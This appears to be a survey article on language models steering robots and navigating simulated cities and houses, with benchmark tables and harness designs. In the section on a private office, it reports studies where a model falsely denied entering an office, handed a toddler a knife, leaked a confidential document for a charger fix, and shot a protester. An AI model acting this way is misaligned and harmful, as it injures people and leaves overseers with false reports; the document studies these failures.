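|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
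| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 27% |
| Grok 4 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

For the baseline, three people steered the robot from a web page with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. Their 95% average is consistent with one failure in 18 attempts. The gap between people and models is far too large to be chance, but the order of the best models isn't reliable, since Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30 runs and Claude Opus 4.1 in 11. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had tuned for reasoning about the physical world, did worse than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro.

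In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 lost its bearings while trying to get a better look at one of three packages in view. It rotated the robot 45° to the right, and the packages left the frame. Claude wrote that it had overshot and needed to swing back 90°. The robot turned left by 90°, and then by another 90°. Claude took a photo and wrote, "I'm lost! Time to go back to base and get my bearings".

After the turn to the right, a single 45° turn to the left would have brought the packages back into view. Claude instead made two 90° turns to the left. The first put the robot 45° too far left, and the second put it 135° too far left. The tool had confirmed each angle, so Claude could have worked out the robot's direction by adding up the turns, without using the photos. In this run, at least, the model failed to keep track of its turns. Supplying a map didn't prevent this, because the model was steering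 by what it expected to see in the photos.

The Plan task tested the map itself. The models kept picking points on a straight line from the robot to the target, ignoring the walls in between. Claude had the best score, 60%, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute it to luck, because after repeated failed attempts the robot sometimes drifted round the corner to within 4 metres of the kitchen and could then go there in one move.

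Errors of this kind can do damage. The models tried to drive the robot down stairs before the researchers told them it had wheels. Afterwards they avoided stairs they recognised, but they often mistook stairs for ramps or other surfaces. One model moved closer to some stairs to take a picture so that it could warn people about them, and drove off the edge.

### Stronger models in the second half of 2026

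Language models have improved much faster at writing software for robots than at steering them by eye. In August 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of its employees, none of them robotics experts, to program a robot dog to fetch beach balls, and let only one team use Claude. That team took about half as long. Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the work alone because it got stuck on connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the tasks less than a year later with Claude Opus 4.7 working by itself. Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on everything the people had completed.

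Opus 4.7 is also on the plateau in the navigation suite, so the two results, a few weeks apart, are for the same model. Connecting to a robot and writing its control code are software problems, and a program can track the robot's position by dead reckoning. But when the model chooses the next move from a camera image, it has to keep track of position itself. Ilie and colleagues say that language models are far from having solved robotics.

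The best evidence on newer models comes from Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). The company had models control a simulated Unitree G1 on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of the 100 episodes.

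This is a stricter test of what a model learns from practice than oneshot_course. In the hallway, a model could memorise commands that had worked before, but here a memorised path is useless because the room has changed. Anything that carried over must have been more general, such as code for turning by a set angle or a note about how the robot responds. With 100 episodes, the margin of error is about ten points either way.

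However, the tasks behind the 61% also require handling objects, so an episode may fail for reasons unrelated to a lost pose. The figure doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would get a robot round the office loop.

### A private office and a denial

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to a model's good behaviour when it steers a robot. The four researchers, all at Anthropic, tested the five latest generally available Claude models on six everyday scenarios. Each model faced the scenarios both in written descriptions and while controlling a simulated robot.

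In writing, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. When they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100 simulations of another scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 denied that the robot had entered a private office, although it knew or suspected otherwise. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures and caution that the rates don't reflect the real world.

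Misreading the surroundings could explain much of this. A written description already contains the facts that matter, including that the person asking is a toddler, that the object is a knife, and that the office is private. A model steering a robot has to get them from images, and if it has lost its position, it can unintentionally order a turn into the wrong doorway. The danger is probably also harder to notice in the robot version. A sentence that mentions a toddler and a knife together makes the danger obvious, but a model in the middle of a long task may see both without connecting them. Part of the gap could therefore come from inattention instead of poor perception.

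In Butter-Bench, Sharrock and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.1 that its battery was low and its charger was broken, and offered to fix the charger in return for a picture of a laptop screen that showed a confidential document. Claude sent the picture, but they note that it may not have understood that the document was confidential.

Confusion can explain why the robot entered the office and why the model was unsure afterwards whether it had, but it is a much weaker excuse for the denial. An unsure model could truthfully say that it may have gone in. Fable 5.1 flatly denied entering while at least suspecting that it had, which is a false report however confused it was about its position. The figure combines runs in which the model knew it had entered with runs in which it only suspected so, and the runs in which it knew are more serious. Neither kind is evidence that the model planned to enter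 the office. The entry looks like a navigation or attention failure that the model then reported dishonestly.

In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), GPT-5.6 steered a simulated delivery robot and, in 21 of 30 runs, shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance. It apparently did so by choice, not because it had misread the scene.

A variation on the compass experiment could measure how much of the office result comes from confusion. A simulator always tracks which room the robot is in, so the harness could print the room's name next to each camera image, as Berman and colleagues did with the heading. If the model then stopped entering the office, it had probably been lost. If it still went in and still denied it, confusion about its position could no longer explain the result.

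## Walking across a simulated Hong Kong

The office loop that every model failed was an informal test in one building. *UrbanGround* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 810 tasks in a simulated Hong Kong to measure how navigation breaks down over longer distances. The simulation combines a public, textured 3D model of the whole territory, made from aerial photographs, with a public map of its footpaths, which switch repeatedly between street level and raised walkways. Buildings, walls and slopes stop the agent as they would stop a person.

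On each turn, the model receives a first-person image, the task and a text history of the run, and chooses one action. It can walk or sprint for up to two seconds, turn its view, jump, or open a map. It can pan, zoom and rotate the open map, but has to close it before walking again. The simulation pauses while the model thinks, so a slow model loses no time.

The map shows the city from above and marks the agent's location and, on long walks, the destination. It never shows a route, and the model isn't given coordinates or the remaining distance. Ju and colleagues don't describe a marker for the agent's heading.

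A walk succeeds if it ends within 15 metres of the destination. It ends automatically on arrival, when the model signals that it is finished, or after 150 turns, which allow at most 300 seconds of movement. Human testers completed all 810 tasks within the same limit.

### From naming a shop to crossing several streets

Ju and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. The first three rows of the table cover multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would score 25%.

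| Task | Lowest score | Highest score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise something near the start | 75% | 94% | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| Say which direction something lies in | 23% | 58% | Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Look around nearby for an answer | 46% | 83% | Claude Opus 5 |
| Walk to a visible destination | 15% | 81% | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Follow written directions | 6% | 42% | Kimi K3 |
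| Find a requested kind of place | 8% | 37% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Work out which place a user needs, then go there | 3% | 15% | Four models tied |
| Walk to a destination several streets away | 0% | 5% | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Visit several places in any order | 0% | 3% | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 5 |

The percentages are consistent with 80 long walks per model. If that number is right, the twelve models together reached the destination in 12 of 960 attempts. GPT-5.6 Luna arrived four times, and six models never arrived.

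Success also fell with distance within the easier tasks. Ju and colleagues separately sorted the walks to visible destinations and the walks with written directions into four equal groups by straight-line distance. Most of the successes were in the nearer groups, so failure becomes gradually more common with distance and can begin while the destination is still in sight.

No model succeeded on more than 15% of the tasks in which it had to work out which place would meet a user's need. The walks were about as long as those to visible destinations, so distance is not the only difficulty.

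### Walks that ended nearer the goal

More than half of the long walks ended nearer the destination than they started. Ju and colleagues conclude that the agents often find a useful direction but can't keep track of the route long enough to finish.

Ending nearer on more than half of the walks is weak evidence by itself, because an agent wandering at random would do so almost half the time. GPT-5.5 ended nearer on 46 of its 80 walks, which could easily be luck. A second, more informative analysis compares where each of GPT-5.5's walks ended with the closest point it reached.

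| GPT-5.5 on long walks | Where the walk ended | Closest point reached |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived | 0% | 0% |
| Nearer than at the start | 57.5% | 98.8% |
| At least a fifth nearer | 33.8% | 67.5% |
| Average distance left, compared with the start | 98.9% | 67.3% |

An agent that walked straight in a random direction would get at least a fifth nearer to its destination on about 30% of walks. GPT-5.5 did so on 54 walks (67.5%), so it usually had some information about where the destination was. On average it got a third of the way there and then lost nearly all of that progress. Only half of the 54 walks ended at least a fifth nearer.

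In other failed walks, the agent stopped short and declared that it had arrived, never made real progress, or was still on its way when the turns ran out. Losing earlier progress was the most prominent pattern in GPT-5.5's walks.

### A footbridge and a blocked road

Ju and colleagues describe two of GPT-5.5's long walks in detail. In one, a hedge blocks the direct way. The model notices a ramp, takes it up to a footbridge, follows the bridge across a complicated interchange and continues towards its destination. It navigates this part of the walk well, although it doesn't get there in the end.

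In the other, the model estimates the direction of the destination and sends the agent straight across a road. An obstacle in the middle of the road stops the agent, but the model keeps ordering forward moves and never tries a different route.

The two walks differ in whether the model takes a detour. Suppose the destination is 300 metres away, directly across a main road, and the nearest footbridge is 80 metres along the pavement. Walking to the bridge increases the straight-line distance to about 310 metres. A model that chooses each move to bring the agent nearer will skip the bridge and step into the road. Gemini had the same problem in Pokémon when the only route to a nearby goal first led away from it.

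The blocked crossing also shows how mistakes compound in a closed loop, where each move determines what the model sees next. On a written grid, a mistake doesn't change the next instruction. In the city, once the agent has stepped off the pavement, its camera faces the obstacle, and a ramp or crossing that was visible before may now be out of view.

A blocked move leaves the agent where it was, so the next image is almost the same as the last. The model gets only text and screenshots, so it has to work out from the nearly unchanged image that it didn't move. If it misses that, its text history contains a forward move that never happened, and it makes the same choice again in the same situation, much like the models that circled in the text mazes.

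As with written moves, the damage depends on how quickly the model recovers. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of getting stuck on each turn when it is moving freely. If it has a 20% chance of freeing itself on each stuck turn, it will move freely on about 137 of its 150 turns on average. If that chance is only 1%, the average falls to about 72.

A wrong turn can set an agent back more than a blocked move, because the agent keeps moving and loses progress it had already made. This is consistent with GPT-5.5's average walk, which got a third of the way to the destination but ended almost as far from it as it began.

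### When a street closes

In another test, a footpath closes while the agent is walking. The model receives one written notice identifying the closed segment, with an instruction to open the map, where the closure remains marked. The model fails the task if it crosses the closed segment after receiving the notice.

Ten models completed none of these walks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 each completed 3.3%, which is probably one walk out of 30. Because the models nearly always fail long walks even without a closure, these scores are weak evidence of how well they adapt to one.

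The share of runs that respected the closure ranged from 10% for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro to 47% for Claude Opus 5. Even an agent that stood still would have respected it, so in most runs the agent walked across a line that the model had just read about. The taxi models that got lost after forced detours had no such warning. The agents stayed on the pedestrian network for 93% to 98% of their moving time, but they often followed a route that had been closed.

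Moving crowds caused a different problem. When Ju and colleagues added pedestrians to the long walks, the models collided with them in 76% to 90% of runs.

### Why the map was not enough

The agent's exact location was available on every long walk, so losing track of position can't be the whole explanation. A model that opened the map could discard its own estimate and start again from the marker, but it had to use turns to do this and match the map to the street.

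That matching may be the hard part. In *360CityArena*, Watanabe, Miyai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 with and without a location marker in Akihabara, a Tokyo district they reconstructed from 360-degree video. Their marker also showed the agent's heading. Without it, GPT-5 found 6 of 25 landmarks from a written description, compared with 4 with it, and correctly answered 12 of 25 questions about how landmarks lie relative to one another, compared with 8. It did slightly worse without the marker at finding landmarks from a photograph. These differences are small enough to be chance, but a marker that GPT-5 could use well should have produced a clear gain.

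Four other causes could explain the long walks: heading, route planning, obstacles and the turn limit.

The model needs to know which way the agent is facing to convert a direction on the map into left or right, and the map apparently doesn't show this. The model can find out by opening the map, closing it, walking a little and opening it again to see which way the marker moved, but this takes four turns. A compass reading would make these steps unnecessary, and it helped every model that steered the robot dog.

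However, scores on the direction questions don't reliably predict how often a model arrives. Gemini 3.8 Flash tied for the best score, 58%, but didn't complete any long walks. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 48% and arrived most often.

The models had to find a walkable route on an overhead picture of a city whose paths run on several levels. All twelve did better on walks with written directions than on long walks, but the walks with directions were also shorter.

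*WayTrace* (Patel, Frey and colleagues, 2026) uses a web map to plan the robot's route and supply ordinary walking directions. Every two seconds, a language model chooses which step applies, based on the directions, recent camera images and a satellite image rotated so that the robot's heading points up. It then outputs a short command, such as "Turn left at the intersection". A second model draws the path for that command on the camera image, and a separate controller follows the path and avoids obstacles.

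In a simulated Zurich old town, the system completed 83% of its missions. It completed 63% when its position reading drifted by about 7 metres, so a rough position was enough for most of them. The system relieved the language model of planning, obstacle avoidance and much of the work of relating the map to the street, but the results don't show which of these mattered most.

Walks to a visible destination need no map and almost no route planning, yet eight of the twelve models failed at least half of them. GPT-5.4 completed 15% of these walks and GPT-5.5 completed 75%, although their scores on the local questions were only seven points apart. Many failures must therefore come from trouble getting from one place to another.

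It doesn't explain the collapse on long walks, though. If a long walk were equivalent to five short ones in a row, GPT-5.5 would have finished about a quarter of the long walks, but it finished none. In Akihabara, where the agent moved along filmed paths and nothing could block it, six models from 2025 still completed at most 4% of the walks to a goal marked on a map. People who knew the area completed 92%.

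Looking around and using the map count toward the turn limit, which leaves fewer turns for walking. Ten map checks of three turns each and 30 turns of looking would leave 90 moves, or three minutes of walking. But only 27 of GPT-5.5's 80 walks ended at least a fifth nearer the destination than they started. The other 53 ended with little progress, so more turns would have helped them only if the model also began to navigate better.

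Route planning and heading are the most likely reasons that long walks go so much worse than short ones, because a visible destination removes most of the need for both. Obstacles cause failures at every distance, and poor recovery makes each failure worse.

### Estimating the position in a separate call

*Can MLLMs Find Their Way in a City?* reports far higher success on walks of about 2 kilometres. Its agent moves through Google Street View in New York, Tokyo, Vienna and São Paulo, with 100 routes in each city. The model is given the name of its destination but no map or directions. At every intersection, it gets one photograph of each street it could take and that street's compass bearing. Once it picks a street, the agent jumps to the next intersection. A run ends after 150 decisions.

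The researchers compared the models alone with AgentNav, a system that splits up the work. At every third decision, a separate call to the same model only estimates the agent's position, for example "Intersection of 9th Avenue and West 57th Street". That estimate is added to the prompt for the main call, in which the model writes down the destination's exact location, the agent's current location and walking directions between the two, and then chooses a street. AgentNav also keeps a short note that the model rewrites at each intersection, a list of past choices, and a record of what the agent did on earlier visits to the same place.

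The table shows the share of routes completed by each model alone and then with AgentNav.

| Model | New York | Tokyo | Vienna | São Paulo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% → 94% | 10% → 30% | 11% → 56% | 7% → 29% |
| o3 | 48% → 95% | 7% → 27% | 9% → 38% | 6% → 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15% → 92% | 5% → 17% | 2% → 32% | 5% → 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% → 73% | 8% → 17% | 1% → 17% | 5% → 12% |

Other methods helped GPT-4.1 much less in New York. Chain of thought raised its score from 15% to 21%, and asking it to review its own answers gave scores of 16% to 22%. An automatic method for improving prompts reached 37%, and an earlier system built for city navigation reached 39%. In São Paulo, that earlier system and AgentNav both scored 22%.

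The researchers also added AgentNav's parts to GPT-4.1 one at a time. The three kinds of memory together raised the success rate from 15% to 35%. Having the model write down the destination's location raised it to 66%, and having it write full walking directions from its current position raised it to 92%.

None of these steps adds or removes only the separate position call, so its contribution is unclear. The researchers say that dividing the work this way improved performance. But they also tried seven other elaborate prompts without the written directions, which scored 19% to 30% in New York. The examples they print of these prompts include an estimated position. An estimated position seems to have helped the model mainly when it also had to write a route from there.

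The position estimates could be quite rough. Three of the sample prompts appear to start at the same corner, since they share the same street bearings and the same destination, the Empire State Building, but the estimated position is a different intersection in each. All three intersections are on or near the Lower East Side, which is close enough to choose the right general direction.

New York probably suits this method because its numbered grid and street signs make it easy to tell where one is, and because the models were trained on so much text about the city. In Tokyo, the agent sometimes got stuck in a loop when it couldn't use the Japanese signs to work out its position.

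The decision scores help explain why success can jump so sharply. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it shortened the remaining walk. In New York, GPT-4.1 was right 42% of the time alone and 75% of the time with AgentNav. If each correct choice brings the agent one intersection nearer and each wrong one takes it one farther away, an agent that is right 42% of the time drifts away from its destination. At 75%, it gains one intersection for every two decisions, so a typical New York route of 44 intersections takes about 88 decisions, well within the limit of 150. To finish such a route within the limit, the agent must be right about 65% of the time.

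This estimate is crude, since some runs go smoothly and others loop, but it shows how much walking differs from navigating a written grid, where one uncorrected mistake spoils the answer. On Street View, an agent that takes a wrong street can turn round at the next corner, but in the simulated Hong Kong it can get stuck against an obstacle.

The Street View agent also always knew the bearing of each street, and one decision moved it a whole block, whereas a Hong Kong agent needs many two-second moves to cover the same distance. The Street View agent did much better, even though it had no map showing its location. The cities and models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the view that knowledge of their position was not the main thing the Hong Kong agents lacked.

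### GPT-6 Astra in Minecraft cities

The strongest evidence on newer models comes from *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests them in Minecraft on volunteers' reconstructions of 30 real places, including Midtown Manhattan, Cape Town and Buckingham Palace. In each of 180 tasks, the model has to visit 2 to 12 named destinations in order. It has a map with the destinations marked, and a marker appears in its view when it is within 32 blocks of one. The model can write scripts that combine many moves, and it has 500 turns.

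| Model | Outdoor tasks | Indoor tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 24% |

GPT-6 Astra's agent walked an average of about 1,030 blocks per Minecraft task, so these routes are long. In the Hong Kong test, Claude Opus 5 completed 2.5% of the long walks and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed none. Both models did far better in Minecraft, so its tasks are much easier for them, and GPT-6 Astra's 87% there does not predict its score in Hong Kong.

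Scripts may be one reason. GPT-6 Astra averaged 106 turns per task, fewer than the 150 allowed in Hong Kong, but a single turn could contain a long sequence of rotations and steps. The model could also ask for a new image partway through a script and stop the script if something was in the way. The markers near each destination and the simpler scenery probably helped too.

More reasoning clearly helped in this test, unlike in most of the robot dog trials. Claude Opus 5 completed 51% of all tasks at its maximum reasoning setting and 35% at its lowest. At the lowest setting, its agent walked more than twice as far, about 4,450 blocks per task versus 2,020, which suggests a lot of wandering. In more than half of the failures across the models in this study, the agent had not reached even the first destination.

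None of these city tests includes Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The closest result for the Fable models comes from indoor tests in *WorldLeague* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026), where Claude Fable 5.2 did best of 13 systems, completing 13 of 60 simulated robot tasks. Many of those tasks also involve handling objects.

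## Giving indoor navigation agents a map

In the simulated Hong Kong, the models could open a finished map. An agent in an unfamiliar house usually has no map, so the agent or its harness has to build one along the way. Researchers have compared several ways of doing this, mostly on vision-and-language navigation, a task in which an agent in a scanned or simulated building follows a written instruction such as "go past the sofa and stop at the stairs".

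The best-known dataset, Room-to-Room (R2R), has 7,189 routes through scanned buildings, with three instructions for each. A typical route is about 10 metres long. In the original version, the agent moves between fixed viewpoints. At each one, the harness shows the surroundings and lists the neighbouring viewpoints the agent can move to. Each move is exact, so the agent's position never drifts, but the agent still has to keep track of which places it has visited and how much of the instruction it has completed. In a later version, R2R-CE, the agent moves freely through the building without fixed viewpoints.

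### Success rate and path length

In R2R, a walk succeeds if the agent stops within 3 metres of the goal. The success rate ignores how far the agent walked, so researchers also report success weighted by path length (SPL), which *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) introduced. A failed walk scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest route divided by the distance walked, capped at 1. SPL is the average score over all walks.

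| Walk | Shortest route | Distance walked | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | 10 m | Stopped at the goal | 1 |
| 2 | 10 m | 16 m | Stopped at the goal | 0.625 |
| 3 | 10 m | 14 m | Passed the goal and walked on | 0 |

The success rate here is 67%, and SPL is 1.625/3, or about 0.54. Oracle success, which counts every walk that came within 3 metres of the goal at any point, is 100%.

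The 2018 paper suggested that an SPL of 0.5 would be a good result in unfamiliar, reasonably complex buildings. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that an agent loses no points for turning on the spot, even if it spins round repeatedly to find its bearings. It also notes that scores from datasets with different route lengths aren't comparable. A 2-metre detour lowers the score to 0.71 on a 5-metre route but only to 0.91 on a 20-metre one.

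### The prompt after three moves

*NavGPT* (Zhou, Hong and Wu, 2023) had GPT-4 navigate from text alone. At each viewpoint, other models described 24 camera views and listed nearby objects with their directions and distances. GPT-4 then wrote a thought and chose the next viewpoint. The harness added the observation, thought and action to a history, and GPT-3.5 shortened the old observations to limit the prompt's length.

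The agent in *MapGPT* (2024) also gets a text graph of the building. The harness numbers each place when the agent first sees it and records which places connect. The graph has no coordinates or distances.

Suppose an agent has to go past the sofa, through the doorway and stop at the stairs. It passes the sofa but then goes into the kitchen instead of through the doorway, and ends up in a pantry. With a text history, the main parts of its prompt would look roughly like this:

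```
Instruction: Go past the sofa, through the doorway, stop at the stairs.
History:
1. Saw a living room, sofa ahead, window to the left.
   Thought: the sofa comes first. Moved ahead.
2. Saw a doorway to the right and a bright room ahead.
   Thought: the bright room may lead to the stairs. Moved ahead.
3. Saw a kitchen with a narrow opening at the back.
   Thought: no stairs yet, keep going. Moved ahead.
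Now: a pantry with shelves on three sides.
Options: the kitchen, behind you.
```

With a text graph, it would look like this:

```
Instruction: Go past the sofa, through the doorway, stop at the stairs.
History: step 0: forward to the sofa; step 1: forward to the bright
room; step 2: forward to the narrow opening
Trajectory: Place 0 1 4 5
Map: Place 0 is connected with Places 1, 2
     Place 1 is connected with Places 0, 3, 4
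     Place 4 is connected with Places 1, 5
     Place 5 is connected with Places 4
Not yet visited: Place 2 (window), Place 3 (doorway)
Last plan: cross the bright room and look for stairs.
Options: A. stop   B. turn around to Place 4
```

Both prompts contain the clue the agent needs, the doorway it passed at the second viewpoint. With the history, the model has to notice the doorway in an old observation and work out that reaching it takes two moves back and then one more. GPT-3.5 may have removed the doorway when it shortened that observation. With the graph, the model can see that Place 3 is unvisited and that the route there is 4, 1, 3. It still has to decide that the doorway at Place 3 is the one in the instruction.

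### What the graph added

GPT-4 completed 32.9% of 216 R2R walks without the graph and 37.5% with it. It completed 41.2% when it also wrote a plan of several steps and revised it at every move. These figures correspond to 71, 81 and 89 walks, so either gain alone could be luck, though the total gain is more convincing. A version with exact coordinates did worse than no map. *MapGPT* concludes that GPT found precise coordinates hard to use.

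The graph also made the agent turn back more often. On REVERIE, a harder dataset whose instructions describe only a distant target, MapGPT returned to an earlier place on 49% of walks and corrected at least one mistake on 80% of those. NavGPT turned back on 18% of walks and corrected a mistake on 53% of those. MapGPT therefore recovered from an error on about 39% of all walks, compared with about 10% for NavGPT.

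Going back makes walks longer, which lowers SPL, a score out of 100 that combines success with path efficiency. On a larger set of 783 R2R routes, MapGPT with GPT-4 succeeded more often than NavGPT (38.8% against 34%) but had a lower SPL (25.8 against 29). With GPT-4V, which takes images directly as input, MapGPT did better on both measures, with 43.7% success and an SPL of 34.8.

### Both kinds of memory in one framework

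NavGPT and MapGPT differ in more than their memory, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the graph. In *VLN-MME*, Zhao, Zhou and Wu (2025) built both kinds of agent in one framework with the same images and tasks. They tested each kind with direct answers, with a chain of thought, with a review of its own choice, and with both chain of thought and review. The six models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four small open ones.

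The map made little difference. On 200 R2R routes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the better small models, completed 27.5% with the text history and 26.0% with the text map, or three fewer routes. The smallest model, InternVL3-2B, did improve with the map on REVERIE, from 7.3% to 12%.

Adding reasoning mostly hurt performance. Qwen's success rate with the text history fell from 27.5% to 21% when it had to write a chain of thought. The table shows the results for both additions.

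| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Direct answer | Chain of thought and self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Text history | 27.5% | 25.5% |
| Text map | 26.0% | 14.0% |

GPT-5 with a text history scored 38.5% with direct answers, 36% with a chain of thought and 38.5% with both additions. Chain of thought helped on written grids because each line updated the record from the line before. Here the harness already supplied the record, and Qwen's reasoning made little use of it. In the examples Zhao and colleagues print, the model works from the current view and the latest part of the instruction and largely ignores its earlier moves.

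The researchers also sorted the outcomes of Qwen's 200 walks with the text map. Of the 148 failures, 17 came from faulty output and 131 from bad navigation, and 106 of those 131 ended in loops. Of the 52 successes, 42 included some looping, typically near the target, and only two were perfect. Qwen looped even though the prompt listed the places it had visited, much as models circled in the maze even though the harness listed every move.

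The prompt also gave the agent's heading in degrees, the aid that helped most with the robot dog. But the images may have contradicted it. The harness stored four views from each place, facing north, east, south and west, and labelled the one nearest the agent's heading "front". For an agent with a heading of 50°, the "front" view would face due east, 40° away from its actual heading. This mismatch could have caused some of the confusion about direction that the researchers report.

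Zhao and colleagues then picked 25 routes that all the open models had failed and let Qwen ask another model, Qwen3-VL-4B, for advice when it got into trouble. Qwen completed 13 of them. When it was shown examples of typical failures instead, it completed only three or four. The researchers conclude that Qwen had the basic skills but lacked planning and error correction. However, one trigger for asking was moving in a badly wrong direction, and detecting that requires some knowledge of the right route, so the trigger itself may have given Qwen part of the answer.

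These results are compatible with the gain in *MapGPT*, because a text map seems to help only a model that refers to it. That gain came from GPT-4 and was largest when the model also kept a running plan. The map agents in *VLN-MME* apparently had no such plan, and the detailed comparison used a much smaller model.

### How the form of the memory matters

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking on Maps*, varied the memory more widely, using small city maps instead of houses. Each map was a grid of 20 by 20 cells, made from the streets of one of 15 real cities. The agent saw only the 5 by 5 cells around it and visited every marked place. A program chose the shortest path to the next place, so the model did no route planning while it explored. The model then answered 24 multiple-choice questions about each city.

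The researchers compared four kinds of memory:

- the raw dialogue from the exploration;
- an ordered list of the places visited, what was visible at each, and the route between them;
- a graph of places and the roads that connect them;
- a map with estimated positions and the shapes of the roads.

The table shows GPT-5.2's scores. Guessing would give 25%.

| Memory | All questions | Shortest route | Direction | Distance | Size in bits |
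|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw dialogue | 44% | 50% | 53% | 20% | 20,871 |
| Ordered list | 78% | 92% | 75% | 82% | 11,115 |
| Graph | 49% | 92% | 32% | 33% | 2,731 |
| Map | 59% | 93% | 43% | 45% | 3,704 |

All five models did best overall with the ordered list, which was about half as long as the dialogue. The graph was excellent for choosing routes, but every model did worse on direction with it than with the raw dialogue. This makes sense because a list of links shows that two places connect, but not necessarily which one is further north. Giving GPT-5.2 the dialogue along with the graph raised its direction score from 32% to 53%.

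The list may have done well on routes partly because it already contained some of the answers. It stored the paths the agent had walked, which were always the shortest ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% on direction with only the graph. The graph's text may have contained more about direction than GPT-5.2 could use, or the places may have been in Gemini's training data, since at least one question named two real cafés in Paris.

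More elaborate prompts helped the weaker models most. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 56% to 74% when it proposed a plan, drafted several answers and chose among them, while Gemini fell from 86% to 84%. The models answered questions after the exploration was over, so a bad answer had no effect on the next question. They couldn't get caught in a loop, as an agent walking through a house can.

### Letting a program remember which rooms are done

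In other systems, ordinary software builds the map from depth images and the robot's known pose, and the language model only plans. *SayNav* (Rajvanshi, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to find three objects, such as a laptop, an alarm clock and a phone, in simulated houses with 3 to 10 rooms.

The software kept a scene graph, a layered map in which the house contains rooms, rooms contain large objects such as tables, and small objects are near large ones. Doors link the rooms. The language model received the part of the graph for the current room and wrote a short plan, such as going to the table at certain coordinates and looking for the laptop. A separate planner moved the agent. The software also marked which rooms the agent had searched.

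The researchers then gave this last job to a second copy of the language model, which read a room's name and decided whether to search the room, skip it or come back later. The table shows how often the agent found all three objects.

| Map and walking | GPT-3.5, program tracks | GPT-3.5, model tracks | GPT-4, program tracks | GPT-4, model tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect map, perfect walking | 95% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
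| Map from images, perfect walking | 71% | 59% | 70% | 72% |
| Map from images, learned walking | 60% | 47% | 64% | 62% |

GPT-3.5 scored 12 to 18 points lower when it did the tracking itself instead of relying on a program, while GPT-4 scored almost the same. The record was only a short list of rooms, which is much easier to keep than a position and direction over hundreds of moves. Still, even in 2023, a stronger model could do tracking that a weaker one needed a program for.

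Errors in the map reduced success far more, and a better planner can't find an object that is missing from the map. With GPT-4 and perfect walking, success fell from 94% to 70% when the software built the scene graph from images instead of reading the true positions from the simulator.

### Writing memory into a value map

*SkillNav* (2026) stores the memory of past behaviour in the map. The task is to find one kind of object, such as a toilet, in a scanned house. The simulator supplies depth images and the agent's exact pose. At each step the agent looks in six directions, and a multimodal model scores how likely each one is to lead to the object. Software writes the scores onto a grid called a value map, and the agent heads in the direction with the highest score.

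By itself, the model judges each view without knowing what has already failed. It may keep searching an empty bedroom or push against the corner of a bed again and again. SkillNav corrects the scores before the agent chooses, in a fixed order:

1. **Scaling.** If the agent has covered most of a room and nothing looks promising, the software lowers the scores of explored directions and raises those of exits. Suppose the wardrobe scores 4 and the door 3. Multiplying them by 0.5 and 1.5 gives 2 and 4.5, so the agent leaves the room.
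2. **A guaranteed minimum.** When the model has confirmed the target on two steps in a row, the software gives its location the top score of 10. The agent then keeps heading for it even if it disappears from view.
3. **Override.** If the agent has barely moved in two steps, the software sets the failed direction to 0 and forces the agent towards the most open one it hasn't tried. It does something similar if the agent has been switching back and forth between two places.

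The order matters. If scaling came after the guaranteed minimum, for instance, it could push a confirmed target below its minimum score.

The researchers give two reasons for not storing this memory as text. A text history grows with every step, which makes each call more expensive and draws attention away from the current image. The memory also consists of angles, positions and map cells, which a grid can represent more exactly than a few sentences can. A corrected score affects the next move directly, whereas a sentence helps only if the model reads it and acts on it. The looping seen in agents in *VLN-MME* suggests that this last difference is important.

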